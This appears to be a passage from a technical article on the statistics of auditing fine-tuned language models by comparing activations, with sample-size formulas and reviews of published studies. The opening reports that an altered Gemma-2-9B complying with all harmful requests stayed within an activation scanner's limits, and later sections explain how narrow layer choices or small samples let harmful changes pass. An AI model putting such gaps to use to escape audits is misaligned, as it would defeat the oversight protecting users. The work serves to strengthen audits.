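Messenger's second check compares a model with a trusted copy. A model fails if the cosine similarity between its direction and the copy's is below 0.8 (1 means identical), or if its separation differs from the copy's by more than 20 per cent. An altered version of Gemma-2-9B that complied with every harmful request passed the first check with a separation of 4.54. Messenger reports that the second check catches it, but at the layer the scanner selects, the similarity was 0.83 and the separation fell by 15 per cent,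 both within the limits. The model fails only at certain other layers, where the similarity drops as low as 0.70. The study includes no harmless fine-tune of a trusted model, so it can't show how much ordinary training turns the direction.

### Harmful prompts against harmless ones

*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 reasoning examples without harmful content. After fine-tuning, the smaller model fulfilled 20 per cent of 300 harmful requests, up from 10 per cent, and the larger one fulfilled 25 per cent, up from 13 per cent. To find the layers responsible, the paper divided the CKA drift on those 300 requests by the drift on 300 harmless instructions.

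In the smaller model the ratio peaked at layer 23, where the drifts were 0.181 and 0.080. In the larger model it reached 1.50 at layer 17 and fell to 0.70 by layer 24. The paper used the usual CKA estimator, which shrinks each drift by a factor of n/(n + D), so prompt sets with different effective dimensions get different factors. Suppose that the true drifts are equal, and that the activations have an effective dimension of 20 on harmful prompts and 200 on harmless ones:

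- factor for harmful prompts: 300/(300 + 20) = 0.94
- factor for harmless prompts: 300/(300 + 200) = 0.60
- measured ratio: 0.94/0.60 ≈ 1.6

The ratio peaks at 2.27 in the smaller model and 1.50 in the larger one. If the effective dimensions were 20 and 200 in both models, correcting for them would lower these peaks to 1.45 and 0.96.

The paper doesn't report effective dimensions, so these numbers only illustrate the risk. The effective dimension is plausibly lower on harmful prompts, because the paper uses activations from the last token before the answer, and a safety-trained model starts most of its answers to harmful requests similarly. Computing debiased CKA on the existing activations would largely settle the question.

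The ratio did help to choose layers for a remedy, a training penalty on movement along a direction separating refusals from compliance. In the paper's larger model, penalising layers 15 to 19, where the ratio was highest, reduced the share of harmful requests the model fulfilled from 25.3 to 11.3 per cent. Also penalising layers 20 to 23, where the ratio was close to 1 or below it, reduced the share only to 19.3 per cent. The gap is 24 requests out of 300, which is more than the choice of requests would explain. But each version had only one training run, so some of the gap could be variation between runs.

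The paper also concludes that the smaller model begins to encode whether it will refuse at layer 18. The evidence comes from classifiers trained to predict refusals from the original model's activations. The classifier at layer 18 was right 92.3 per cent of the time, against 91.7 per cent for always guessing a refusal. With 300 prompts, that is a difference of about two prompts, which could easily be chance.

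### Scores close to 1

Runwal and colleagues studied three models with eight billion parameters that had gone through mid-training, an extra stage on selected maths, code and science text, and then reinforcement learning. They compared the activations before and after reinforcement learning on 200 prompts each from Wikipedia, general web text and a set of maths problems. The lowest CKA in any layer was between 0.9993 and 0.9999, depending on the model and the text.

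To check stability, Runwal and colleagues drew 20 subsets of 100 prompts and found a standard deviation of at most 0.0001. Comparing these subsets can't reveal CKA's upward bias, because it affects every subset of that size. But the bias is limited because the effective dimension can't exceed the width of 4096. Even at that maximum, by the formula for drift, the largest measured drift of 0.0007 would correspond to a true drift of about 0.03, or 0.04 if the subsets contained duplicates, so the true CKA would still be about 0.96. The sample therefore supports the claim that reinforcement learning barely changed CKA, but it doesn't justify a precision of four decimal places.

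CKA could also be high merely because the prompts differ in length. Runwal and colleagues averaged each prompt's activations over its tokens, and in many models the first token has a few enormous coordinates. If such a coordinate is 1,000 at the first token and near zero elsewhere, its average is 20 for a prompt of 50 tokens and 5 for a prompt of 200. Prompt length could then determine which inputs look similar, and CKA would be near 1 however much the activations changed in other directions. But the weights provide independent evidence that the change was small. In Granite-3.3, one of the three models, reinforcement learning changed the weights by about 0.03 per cent of their overall size, compared with 17.5 per cent for mid-training.

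Runwal and colleagues also report that mid-training changed activations more on some kinds of text than on others. In the last layer of Granite-3.3, CKA fell to 0.63 on maths problems but only to 0.89 on Wikipedia, so the measured drift (1 − CKA) was 3.4 times as large on maths problems. If the true drifts were equal and the activations had an effective dimension of 20 on maths problems, they would need an effective dimension of about 540 on Wikipedia for bias to produce this gap. Bias could account for part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

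Zhang and colleagues wanted to identify models derived from Llama-2-7B. They compared activations on 200 items from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly. The average CKA with Llama-2-7B was 0.96 for derived models and 0.24 for unrelated ones. They needed much less precision because no plausible sampling error would close that gap.

As the sample grew from 10 to 1,000 items, the scores of unrelated models fell and levelled off below 0.2, while those of derived models stayed close to 1. The chance level of CKA, D/(n + D), predicts this fall. If the whole score of 0.24 at n = 200 came from chance, D would be about 62. Some of the score is probably real similarity, so D may be lower.

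If the effective dimension were that low in the other CKA studies, bias would be less of a concern. With 300 inputs and D = 62, the usual estimator would retain 83 per cent of the true drift. If D were no higher than 62 on the harmless instructions in the reasoning study, bias could produce a ratio of at most 1.2, and most of the 2.27 would be real. But Zhang and colleagues used a different model and one kind of question, and a varied set of instructions could easily have a higher effective dimension.

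CKA changes little under fine-tuning, so it is good for identifying a model's origin but poor for measuring how much the model has changed. Zhang and colleagues measured a CKA of 0.9950 between Llama-2-7B and a version fine-tuned on 5 million tokens of financial text. Llemma-7B had 700 billion tokens of further training, 140,000 times as many, yet its CKA of 0.9962 put it slightly closer to the original.

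### Neighbourhoods and shapes

Shenfeld and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. They ran random Wikipedia paragraphs through the original and fine-tuned versions of a three-billion-parameter model, and computed a version of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both models. The score was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning, although the two fine-tuned models did about equally well on the new task.

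The paper doesn't give the number of paragraphs or neighbours. Neighbour-based scores depend on both, so the value of 0.56 can't be compared with results from other papers. The comparison between the two training methods is more reliable, provided both used the same paragraphs. It supports the claim that supervised fine-tuning rearranged neighbourhoods more in these runs, but without an interval or repeated runs, it doesn't show how much larger the effect generally is.

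Malhotra and colleagues used persistent homology, which describes the shape of a cloud of points. The method links all pairs of activations closer together than some distance, then gradually increases that distance. As the distance grows, separate clusters merge, and loops form and later fill in. The method records the distance at which each event happens. They reduced these records to 41 numbers per cloud and tracked them through fine-tuning in four models, using the last-token activations from 250 prompts in each of three groups.

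The paper's best-supported finding is that the shape changes most in the first third of training. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and training objective, the early share of the change was larger than expected if the checkpoints were in random order. The pattern recurred in the three models retrained with new random seeds. This finding is about timing, so it doesn't require an accurate value for any single distance. A noise floor common to every step would spread the measured change more evenly over training and make the early peak harder to see.

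The early changes from helpful and harmless training could not be told apart, so a burst of this size after safety training would not be unusual in an audit.

Malhotra and colleagues also conclude that a model's starting point matters more than its size. One measure of shape fell during fine-tuning in three base models and rose in Phi-3, which had already been instruction-tuned. Phi-3 was the only model in the study that started out that way, so something else about it could explain the difference. Ruling that out would take a few more instruction-tuned models rather than more prompts.

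### When distance and behaviour disagree

Even an accurately measured distance can poorly predict how behaviour changed. Runwal and colleagues found that the training stage that moved activations more had the smaller effect on one model's accuracy. They gave each model 200 maths problems and sampled eight answers to each.

| Nemotron-H, an eight-billion-parameter model | Lowest CKA on maths problems | Share of correct answers |
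|---|---|---|
| Mid-training | about 0.41 | fell from 66.6% to 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.9993 | rose from 61.6% to 83.0% |

Mid-training made the model's typical response about four times as long. In Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning raised the share of correct answers from 43 to 65 per cent while CKA stayed above 0.999, so an auditor who ranked the two stages by CKA would have expected reinforcement learning to make almost no difference.

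Shenfeld and colleagues tested the link between distance and behaviour with far more models. They trained a small network to recognise both digits and items of clothing, fine-tuned it on digits alone, and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing. They repeated this about 500 times for each of several training methods, then fitted a curve to all the runs to check how well different measures of change predicted this forgetting.

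| Measure of change | Share of the variation in forgetting explained |
|---|---|
| KL divergence between the old and new outputs on the digits | 96% |
| Distance between old and new activations | 52–55% |
| Change in weights | 34–58% |

The uncertainty on these figures is at most two percentage points, so a shortage of runs can't explain why activation distance did worse. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the relationship between activation change and forgetting differed between training methods, so the same distance could accompany different amounts of forgetting. A three-layer network is much simpler than a language model, and the link between KL divergence and forgetting was weaker in their language-model experiments, at 71 per cent. Still, the result is a good reason to measure changes in a model's outputs as well as in its activations.

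*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* offers a possible explanation for why Messenger's altered model looked intact. A classifier could tell harmful from harmless prompts by their activations with 98 per cent accuracy before fine-tuning and 98 to 99 per cent afterwards, yet the fine-tuned models fulfilled about twice as many harmful requests. The models apparently still contained the information that a request was harmful, but used it less. The classifier's accuracy may be somewhat inflated, because the harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections and could differ in style.

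The same paper shows that measuring only a few layers can miss a harmful change. In the smaller model, a penalty on layers 20 to 26 removed nearly all movement along the refusal direction in those layers. The share of harmful requests fulfilled fell only from 20.3 to 18.7 per cent, because the activations still moved in later layers. Extending the penalty to layers 19 to 32 returned the share to the original model's 10 per cent. An auditor who measured only layers 20 to 26 after the first attempt would have seen almost no change along the refusal direction, although the model was still nearly twice as likely as the original to fulfil a harmful request.

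Activations can also change without any visible effect on the behaviour being tested. When Malhotra and colleagues fine-tuned three base models, the shape of the activations changed substantially, but the models still refused only 2 to 3 per cent of harmful prompts. A more sensitive comparison of their next-token probabilities did show a change, which the refusal rate was too coarse to detect.

A distance can also miss the part of a change that an auditor could interpret. CKA ignores a shift common to all inputs, so a fine-tuned model could have a CKA of exactly 1 with its base model and still carry the kind of trace that *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* found in average differences.

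## How many activations each claim needs

The published audits used from 16 pairs of prompts to 750 prompts. Whether a given number is enough depends on the claim. The calculations below give the number each claim needs in a single audit, in which a developer has fine-tuned a model of width 4096 to refuse dangerous requests and an auditor compares one layer's activations before and after fine-tuning. Figures without a source are new calculations, not results from a published audit. They start from the Gaussian example, with variance 1 in every coordinate. Each input is an independent prompt that contributes one activation per model.

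### Detecting a shift in the average

Suppose fine-tuning moves the average activation by a vector of length L. The auditor runs each model on its own n prompts, computes the squared distance between the two averages and subtracts the floor of 2d/n. If nothing changed, the result averages zero, with a standard deviation of √(8d)/n, or 181/n.

A one-sided test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate requires a result more than 1.645 standard deviations above zero. For the result to pass that mark 80 per cent of the time, its average has to lie another 0.842 standard deviations higher. Therefore

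L² = (1.645 + 0.842) × 181/n, so n = 450/L²

A shift of length 1 needs 450 activations per model, and a shift of length 0.5 needs 1,800. These numbers come from solving the power formula of Ramdas and colleagues for n. Their fuller version includes the extra noise that a real shift adds, which raises 450 to about 460.

The auditor needs far fewer activations if they name a direction beforehand, for example the one that separates refusals from compliance in the original model. They then compare two averages of a single number, and the difference has a standard deviation of √(2/n). If the shift lies along that direction,

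n = 2 × (1.645 + 0.842)²/L² = 12.4/L²

The gap comes from sampling error in the other 4,095 directions. With 450 inputs per model, sampling error alone produces a squared distance of 18.2 between the two averages, with a standard deviation of about 0.40 across samples. A shift of length 1 adds 1 to the squared distance, which is 2.5 standard deviations, compared with 15 when the same shift is measured only along the named direction.

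The direction only has to be roughly right. If it is 60 degrees from the true shift, the test needs four times as many inputs as it would with a perfectly aligned direction, or about 50 for a shift of length 1. The test does worse than the undirected one only when the angle exceeds about 80 degrees. But in this many dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to the shift, and a test along it would typically need about 51,000 inputs.

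A paired design reduces all these numbers. If old and new values have a correlation of 0.95, the variance of their difference is 0.1 per coordinate instead of 2, and the auditor needs a twentieth as many inputs.

| Length of shift | Separate inputs, no direction | Separate inputs, named direction | Same inputs, no direction | Same inputs, named direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450 | 13 | 23 | fewer than 10 |
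| 0.5 | 1,800 | 50 | 90 | fewer than 10 |
| 0.25 | 7,200 | 200 | 360 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 45,000 | 1,240 | 2,250 | 62 |

The smallest entries are only a guide, because the auditor also has to estimate the variance from those few inputs.

Real activations have unequal variances. If the total variance stays at 4096 but the effective dimension is D, the undirected test with separate inputs needs about

n = 28,800/(√D × L²)

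A shift of length 1 needs 1,290 inputs at D = 500 and 4,070 at D = 50. A lower effective dimension requires more inputs because the same variance is spread over fewer directions, so its errors average out less. *Model Internal Sleuthing* found half the variance of Llama-3.1-8B in 240 directions in the middle layer and in 35 directions in the last. The paper's counts imply an effective dimension of at most about 860 in the middle layer and 130 in the last. If activations are rescaled to the same total variance, a shift of length 1 would need at least 980 inputs in the middle layer and 2,500 in the last.

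One coordinate with a standard deviation of 1,000 would raise the requirement to about 7 million activations, and removing that coordinate would bring it back to 450. Measuring along a named direction perpendicular to the coordinate also avoids the problem, since only the variance along that direction matters. In a paired design, the requirement depends on the variances and effective dimension of the displacements, which can differ a lot from those of the activations.

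### Measuring the size of a change

To detect a change, the auditor needs an estimate that is distinguishable from zero. Reporting the size of the change requires both the bias and the width of the confidence interval to be small compared with the change.

Subtracting the floor removes the bias from the squared distance between averages. An auditor who wants a 95 per cent interval of plus or minus 20 per cent around the squared length, or about 10 per cent around the length, then needs 2,200/L² inputs per model, nearly five times as many as for detection. If both models receive the same inputs, the auditor needs 110/L². Without subtracting the floor, the auditor would need about 82,000 separate inputs to bring the bias below 10 per cent for a shift of length 1.

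The mean squared displacement is easier to plan for because it is an average of one number per prompt. Let c be the standard deviation of that number across prompts, divided by its mean. An interval of plus or minus 10 per cent takes about 384 × c² prompts. Even if c is as large as 1, fewer than 400 prompts are enough, whatever the model's width.

No realistic number of inputs does this for the Wasserstein distance in an independent design, but a weaker claim is possible. *Centered plug-in estimation of Wasserstein distances* (2022) studies a correction in which an auditor takes the measured distance and subtracts the distance between two samples from the same model. If the distances are not squared, the result is on average no larger than the true distance, so it could support a claim that the activations moved by at least some amount. In the Gaussian example, however, this lower bound is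 only about 0.55 for a shift of length 10. Subtracting squared distances gives the correct value for a shift, but the result is not guaranteed to be a lower bound on average, and it failed badly in the earlier example of shrinking activations.

### Comparing layers or sets of prompts

Comparing the shifts on two sets of prompts combines the noise of both estimates. Suppose the squared shift is 3 on harmful prompts and 1 on harmless ones. With separate inputs and the floors removed, the auditor needs about 340 inputs per model in each set to detect the difference with 80 per cent power. If the squared shifts are 1.5 and 1, the auditor needs about 1,540. As before, pairing cuts both numbers to a twentieth.

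Using the same number of harmful and harmless prompts doesn't give the two sets the same bias. If harmful prompts resemble one another and their activations have half the total variance of those on harmless prompts, then with 500 prompts per set the floor is 8.2 for harmful prompts and 16.4 for harmless ones. An auditor who didn't subtract these floors would report much more movement on harmless prompts even if nothing had changed. With the usual CKA estimate, a set with an effective dimension of 50 would need 300 prompts to have the same bias as a set with an effective dimension of 500 and 3,000 prompts. Using an estimator that removes the bias in each set is simpler.

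The same difficulty arises when comparing models. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* estimated the intrinsic dimension of the last layer of Llama 3 8B on five datasets. The estimates ranged from 16 to 23 for the base model and from 9 to 15 for its instruction-tuned version. The two models therefore probably have different Wasserstein floors, so subtracting one model's floor wouldn't correct for the other's.

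Even the effective dimension, which an auditor might use to correct other measures, has a bias that varies between models. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) computed it from token representations averaged over many contexts. The noise left in each average spreads over all directions and makes the estimate too high, while the limited sample of tokens makes it too low. The variance behind that noise differed by a factor of 700 between training runs of the model, so no single correction would have worked for all of them. The paper's remedy is to split the contexts into two halves and compute the measure from the covariance between the halves, since their noise is independent.

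### Claiming that nothing appreciable changed

With 100 separate inputs per model, the undirected test would miss a shift of length 1 about 86 per cent of the time, so an auditor's finding of "no significant change" would usually reflect the small sample. Treating non-significance as a pass also gives the developer a reason to collect less data. At the other extreme, a paired test with 30,000 prompts detects a shift of length 0.03, so almost every harmless update would fail.

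*Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) reverses the hypotheses. Its test assumes that the two distributions differ by at least some margin, and the data have to disprove this. Drug researchers developed such equivalence tests to show that a cheaper medicine works about as well as an established one. With too few inputs, the test fails to show equivalence, so a small sample no longer helps the developer.

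In the worked audit, the auditor sets a margin M for the length of the shift before looking at the fine-tuned model. They report no appreciable shift only if the upper 95 per cent confidence limit for the squared length is below M². If the true shift is zero, about 470/M² separate inputs per model give an 80 per cent chance of meeting this condition. If the true shift is half the margin, the same chance requires about 630/M². Pairing divides both numbers by 20.

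To make the claim for all 32 layers of a model, the auditor needs the upper limit to be below the margin in every layer. If each layer had only an 80 per cent chance of passing, independently of the others, all 32 would pass in fewer than one in a thousand audits. Assuming no true shift, the auditor needs about 770/M² inputs for an 80 per cent chance that all 32 layers pass.

The margin, M, is harder to choose than the sample size. One approach is to measure how far harmless reference fine-tunes move the activations. If M equals the typical reference shift, an audited model that moved equally far would pass only about 5 per cent of the time, however many inputs the auditor used. M therefore has to be larger than the typical reference shift but smaller than any shift known to change the model's behaviour. If no margin meets both conditions, this distance can't support a claim of no appreciable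 change.

Liu and Gandy instead suggest using the smallest margin that the sample can confirm with a chosen power. This is useful for planning, because the auditor can check whether the planned sample gives a small enough margin. But it is a poor basis for the claim itself, because using fewer inputs would widen the margin and so weaken the standard.

Their tests use the kernel Stein discrepancy or MMD. One version of the MMD test assumes that the estimate is normally distributed. In an experiment on images of handwritten digits with 784 coordinates, it gave false claims of equivalence too often when the true distance was at or above the margin. The other version uses a bootstrap that measures only sampling error, so it avoids the duplicates problem described earlier. It kept false claims within the 5 per cent limit, but it is conservative. In the Gaussian example with the median bandwidth,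 it would need about 82,000 inputs per model to rule out a shift of length 1, compared with 470 for the squared distance between averages. Most of the difference arises because the test uses the biased MMD estimate and adds the two models' sampling errors as if they always pointed in the worst direction.

### Planning the audit

The auditor has to measure a few quantities before using the formulas. If the auditor measures them on a harmless reference fine-tune instead of the audited model, every choice can be made before seeing the audited model.

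1. Write down the claim, the distance, the layer, the token position and the population of prompts. Use the same prompts for both models unless there is a reason not to.
2. Run a pilot of about 300 independent prompts through the original model and one reference fine-tune. Record the correlation between old and new values, the spread of the squared displacements, and any coordinates with extreme variance.
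3. Estimate the effective dimension with a correction for the sample of inputs. Chun and colleagues found that on Llama 3 this correction alone did as well as one that also treated the coordinates as a sample. If the plain estimate from 300 prompts is 150, the true value is about 300. If the plain estimate is 280, the corrected value is about 4,200, but a plain estimate of 275 would have given 3,300, so the auditor can only conclude that the dimension is in the thousands.
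4. Measure the split-half floor on the original model, with halves as large as the samples being compared.
5. Plot the estimate against n. With a true squared shift of 1 and separate inputs, an uncorrected squared distance would average 83, 42 and 28 for samples of 100, 200 and 300. A flat line doesn't prove that the bias is gone. The Wasserstein distance in the Gaussian example stays between 87 and 91 from 300 to 3,000 separate inputs, although its true value is zero. The plot is only informative next to the floor.
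6. Make the remaining reference fine-tunes, measure how much they differ, and set the margin.
7. Calculate the final n, allow for prompts that resemble one another, and check the power by simulation.

For the last step, the auditor can adapt the procedure of Reddi and colleagues, who draw two samples from distributions with a known difference, run the whole test, and repeat this many times. The power is the share of repeats in which the test detects the difference. In an audit, the auditor can create the known difference by adding a shift of the target length to half of a fresh set of activations from the original model. This gives a realistic estimate of power even when the activations are far from Gaussian.

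Published results should also report the effective dimension. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) examined how 21 language models represent different languages. In Qwen3-8B, which has a width of 4096, two directions carried 98 per cent of the variance at one layer. Simple classifiers could not identify a text's language from those two directions, but in such layers they identified it from the remaining directions with 96 to 99 per cent accuracy. A distance dominated by two such directions needs few inputs to estimate, but it would barely respond to a change in how the model represents languages.

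Suppose the pilot gives a correlation of 0.95 and a corrected effective dimension of 300 for the displacements. The reference fine-tunes shift the average activation by up to 0.8, so the auditor sets the margin at 1. If the audited model's true shift is 0.5, the auditor needs about 115 independent prompts for an 80 per cent chance of showing that the shift is below the margin. But if they write ten prompts from each template, with a correlation of 0.3 within templates, they need 3.7 times as many, or about 430 prompts from 43 templates.

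### Which distance supports which claim

The next table applies common targets to the main distances, assuming Gaussian activations with 4096 equally important directions, independent prompts and no extreme coordinates. "Separate" means n different prompts for each model, and "paired" means the same n prompts for both, with a correlation of 0.95 between old and new values.

For distances that respond to shifts, detecting a change means finding a shift of length 1 with 80 per cent power. Measuring its size means estimating the squared length to within 20 per cent. Comparing two changes means telling squared lengths of 1.5 and 1 apart, and showing no change means ruling out a shift of length 1 when there is no shift. For CKA and Procrustes, the change is instead noise that lowers the correlation between old and new values to 0.95.

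| Distance | 300 inputs | 3,000 inputs | 30,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between averages, floor removed, separate | Detection half the time | All four claims | All four, for shifts of 0.3 or more |
| Between averages, floor removed, paired | All four claims | All four, for shifts of 0.2 or more | All four, for shifts of 0.07 or more |
| Mean squared displacement, paired | Size, comparison, no change | Same, with narrower intervals | Same, with narrower intervals |
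| Unbiased MMD, median bandwidth, separate | Detection half the time | Detection; comparison with one fixed kernel | Same, for smaller shifts |
| Exact Wasserstein, separate | Detection of shifts of 6 or more | Detection of shifts of 3.5 or more | Detection of shifts of 2 or more, if a solver can cope |
| Full Gaussian formula, separate | Detection of large changes | Detection of large changes | Size of large changes, by extrapolation |
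| Usual CKA, paired | None: reports 7% of the drift | None: reports 42% | Rough size: reports 88% |
| Debiased CKA, paired | Size, comparison, no change | Same, with narrower intervals | Same, with narrower intervals |
| Procrustes, paired | None: reports 4% of the squared distance | None: reports 37% | Rough size: reports 93% |
| Neighbour overlap, paired | Comparison at equal n and k | Comparison at equal n and k | Comparison at equal n and k |

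The Wasserstein entries use an upper limit on the noise, so the test may do somewhat better than listed. They also assume that the auditor knows the floor precisely, so the test may do worse if the floor is poorly measured. Even if the intrinsic dimension were only 20, the error would shrink too slowly with more activations for the distance to measure the size of a small change.

A "no change" entry rules out only changes that the distance can detect. Debiased CKA, for example, can't detect a shift common to all inputs. Ruling out an appreciable change more broadly requires measuring at least the mean squared displacement.

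Many entries depend heavily on the effective dimension, so an auditor should recalculate the table with values from the pilot.

### Where more inputs don't help

Every sample size above applies to the population of prompts the auditor samples from. Suppose fine-tuning shifts activations by 10 on prompts that contain a certain phrase and leaves all others unchanged. If 1 per cent of the prompts contain the phrase, the average shift is only 0.1, and an undirected test with separate inputs needs about 45,000 activations per model. A handful of prompts chosen because they contain the phrase would reveal the same change. If the phrase occurs once in 10,000 prompts, a sample of 3,000 has a 74 per cent chance of missing it. If the phrase never occurs in the auditor's collection, no sample will include it, however large, and the interval around the measured change will shrink towards the wrong value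 as the sample grows.

Having too few training runs sets a similar limit, because adding prompts doesn't reduce the variation between runs. Once the displacement in each fine-tune has been measured well with a few hundred prompts, extra compute is more useful for training more reference fine-tunes.

A claim that the change concerns safety may need the fewest activations, because measuring along a named direction requires only about 12/L², even with separate inputs. Showing that this direction controls refusals requires other evidence, such as an experiment that moves activations along it and counts how often the model then refuses. If the direction has no effect on refusals, using 30,000 inputs only makes the measurement of an irrelevant movement more precise.
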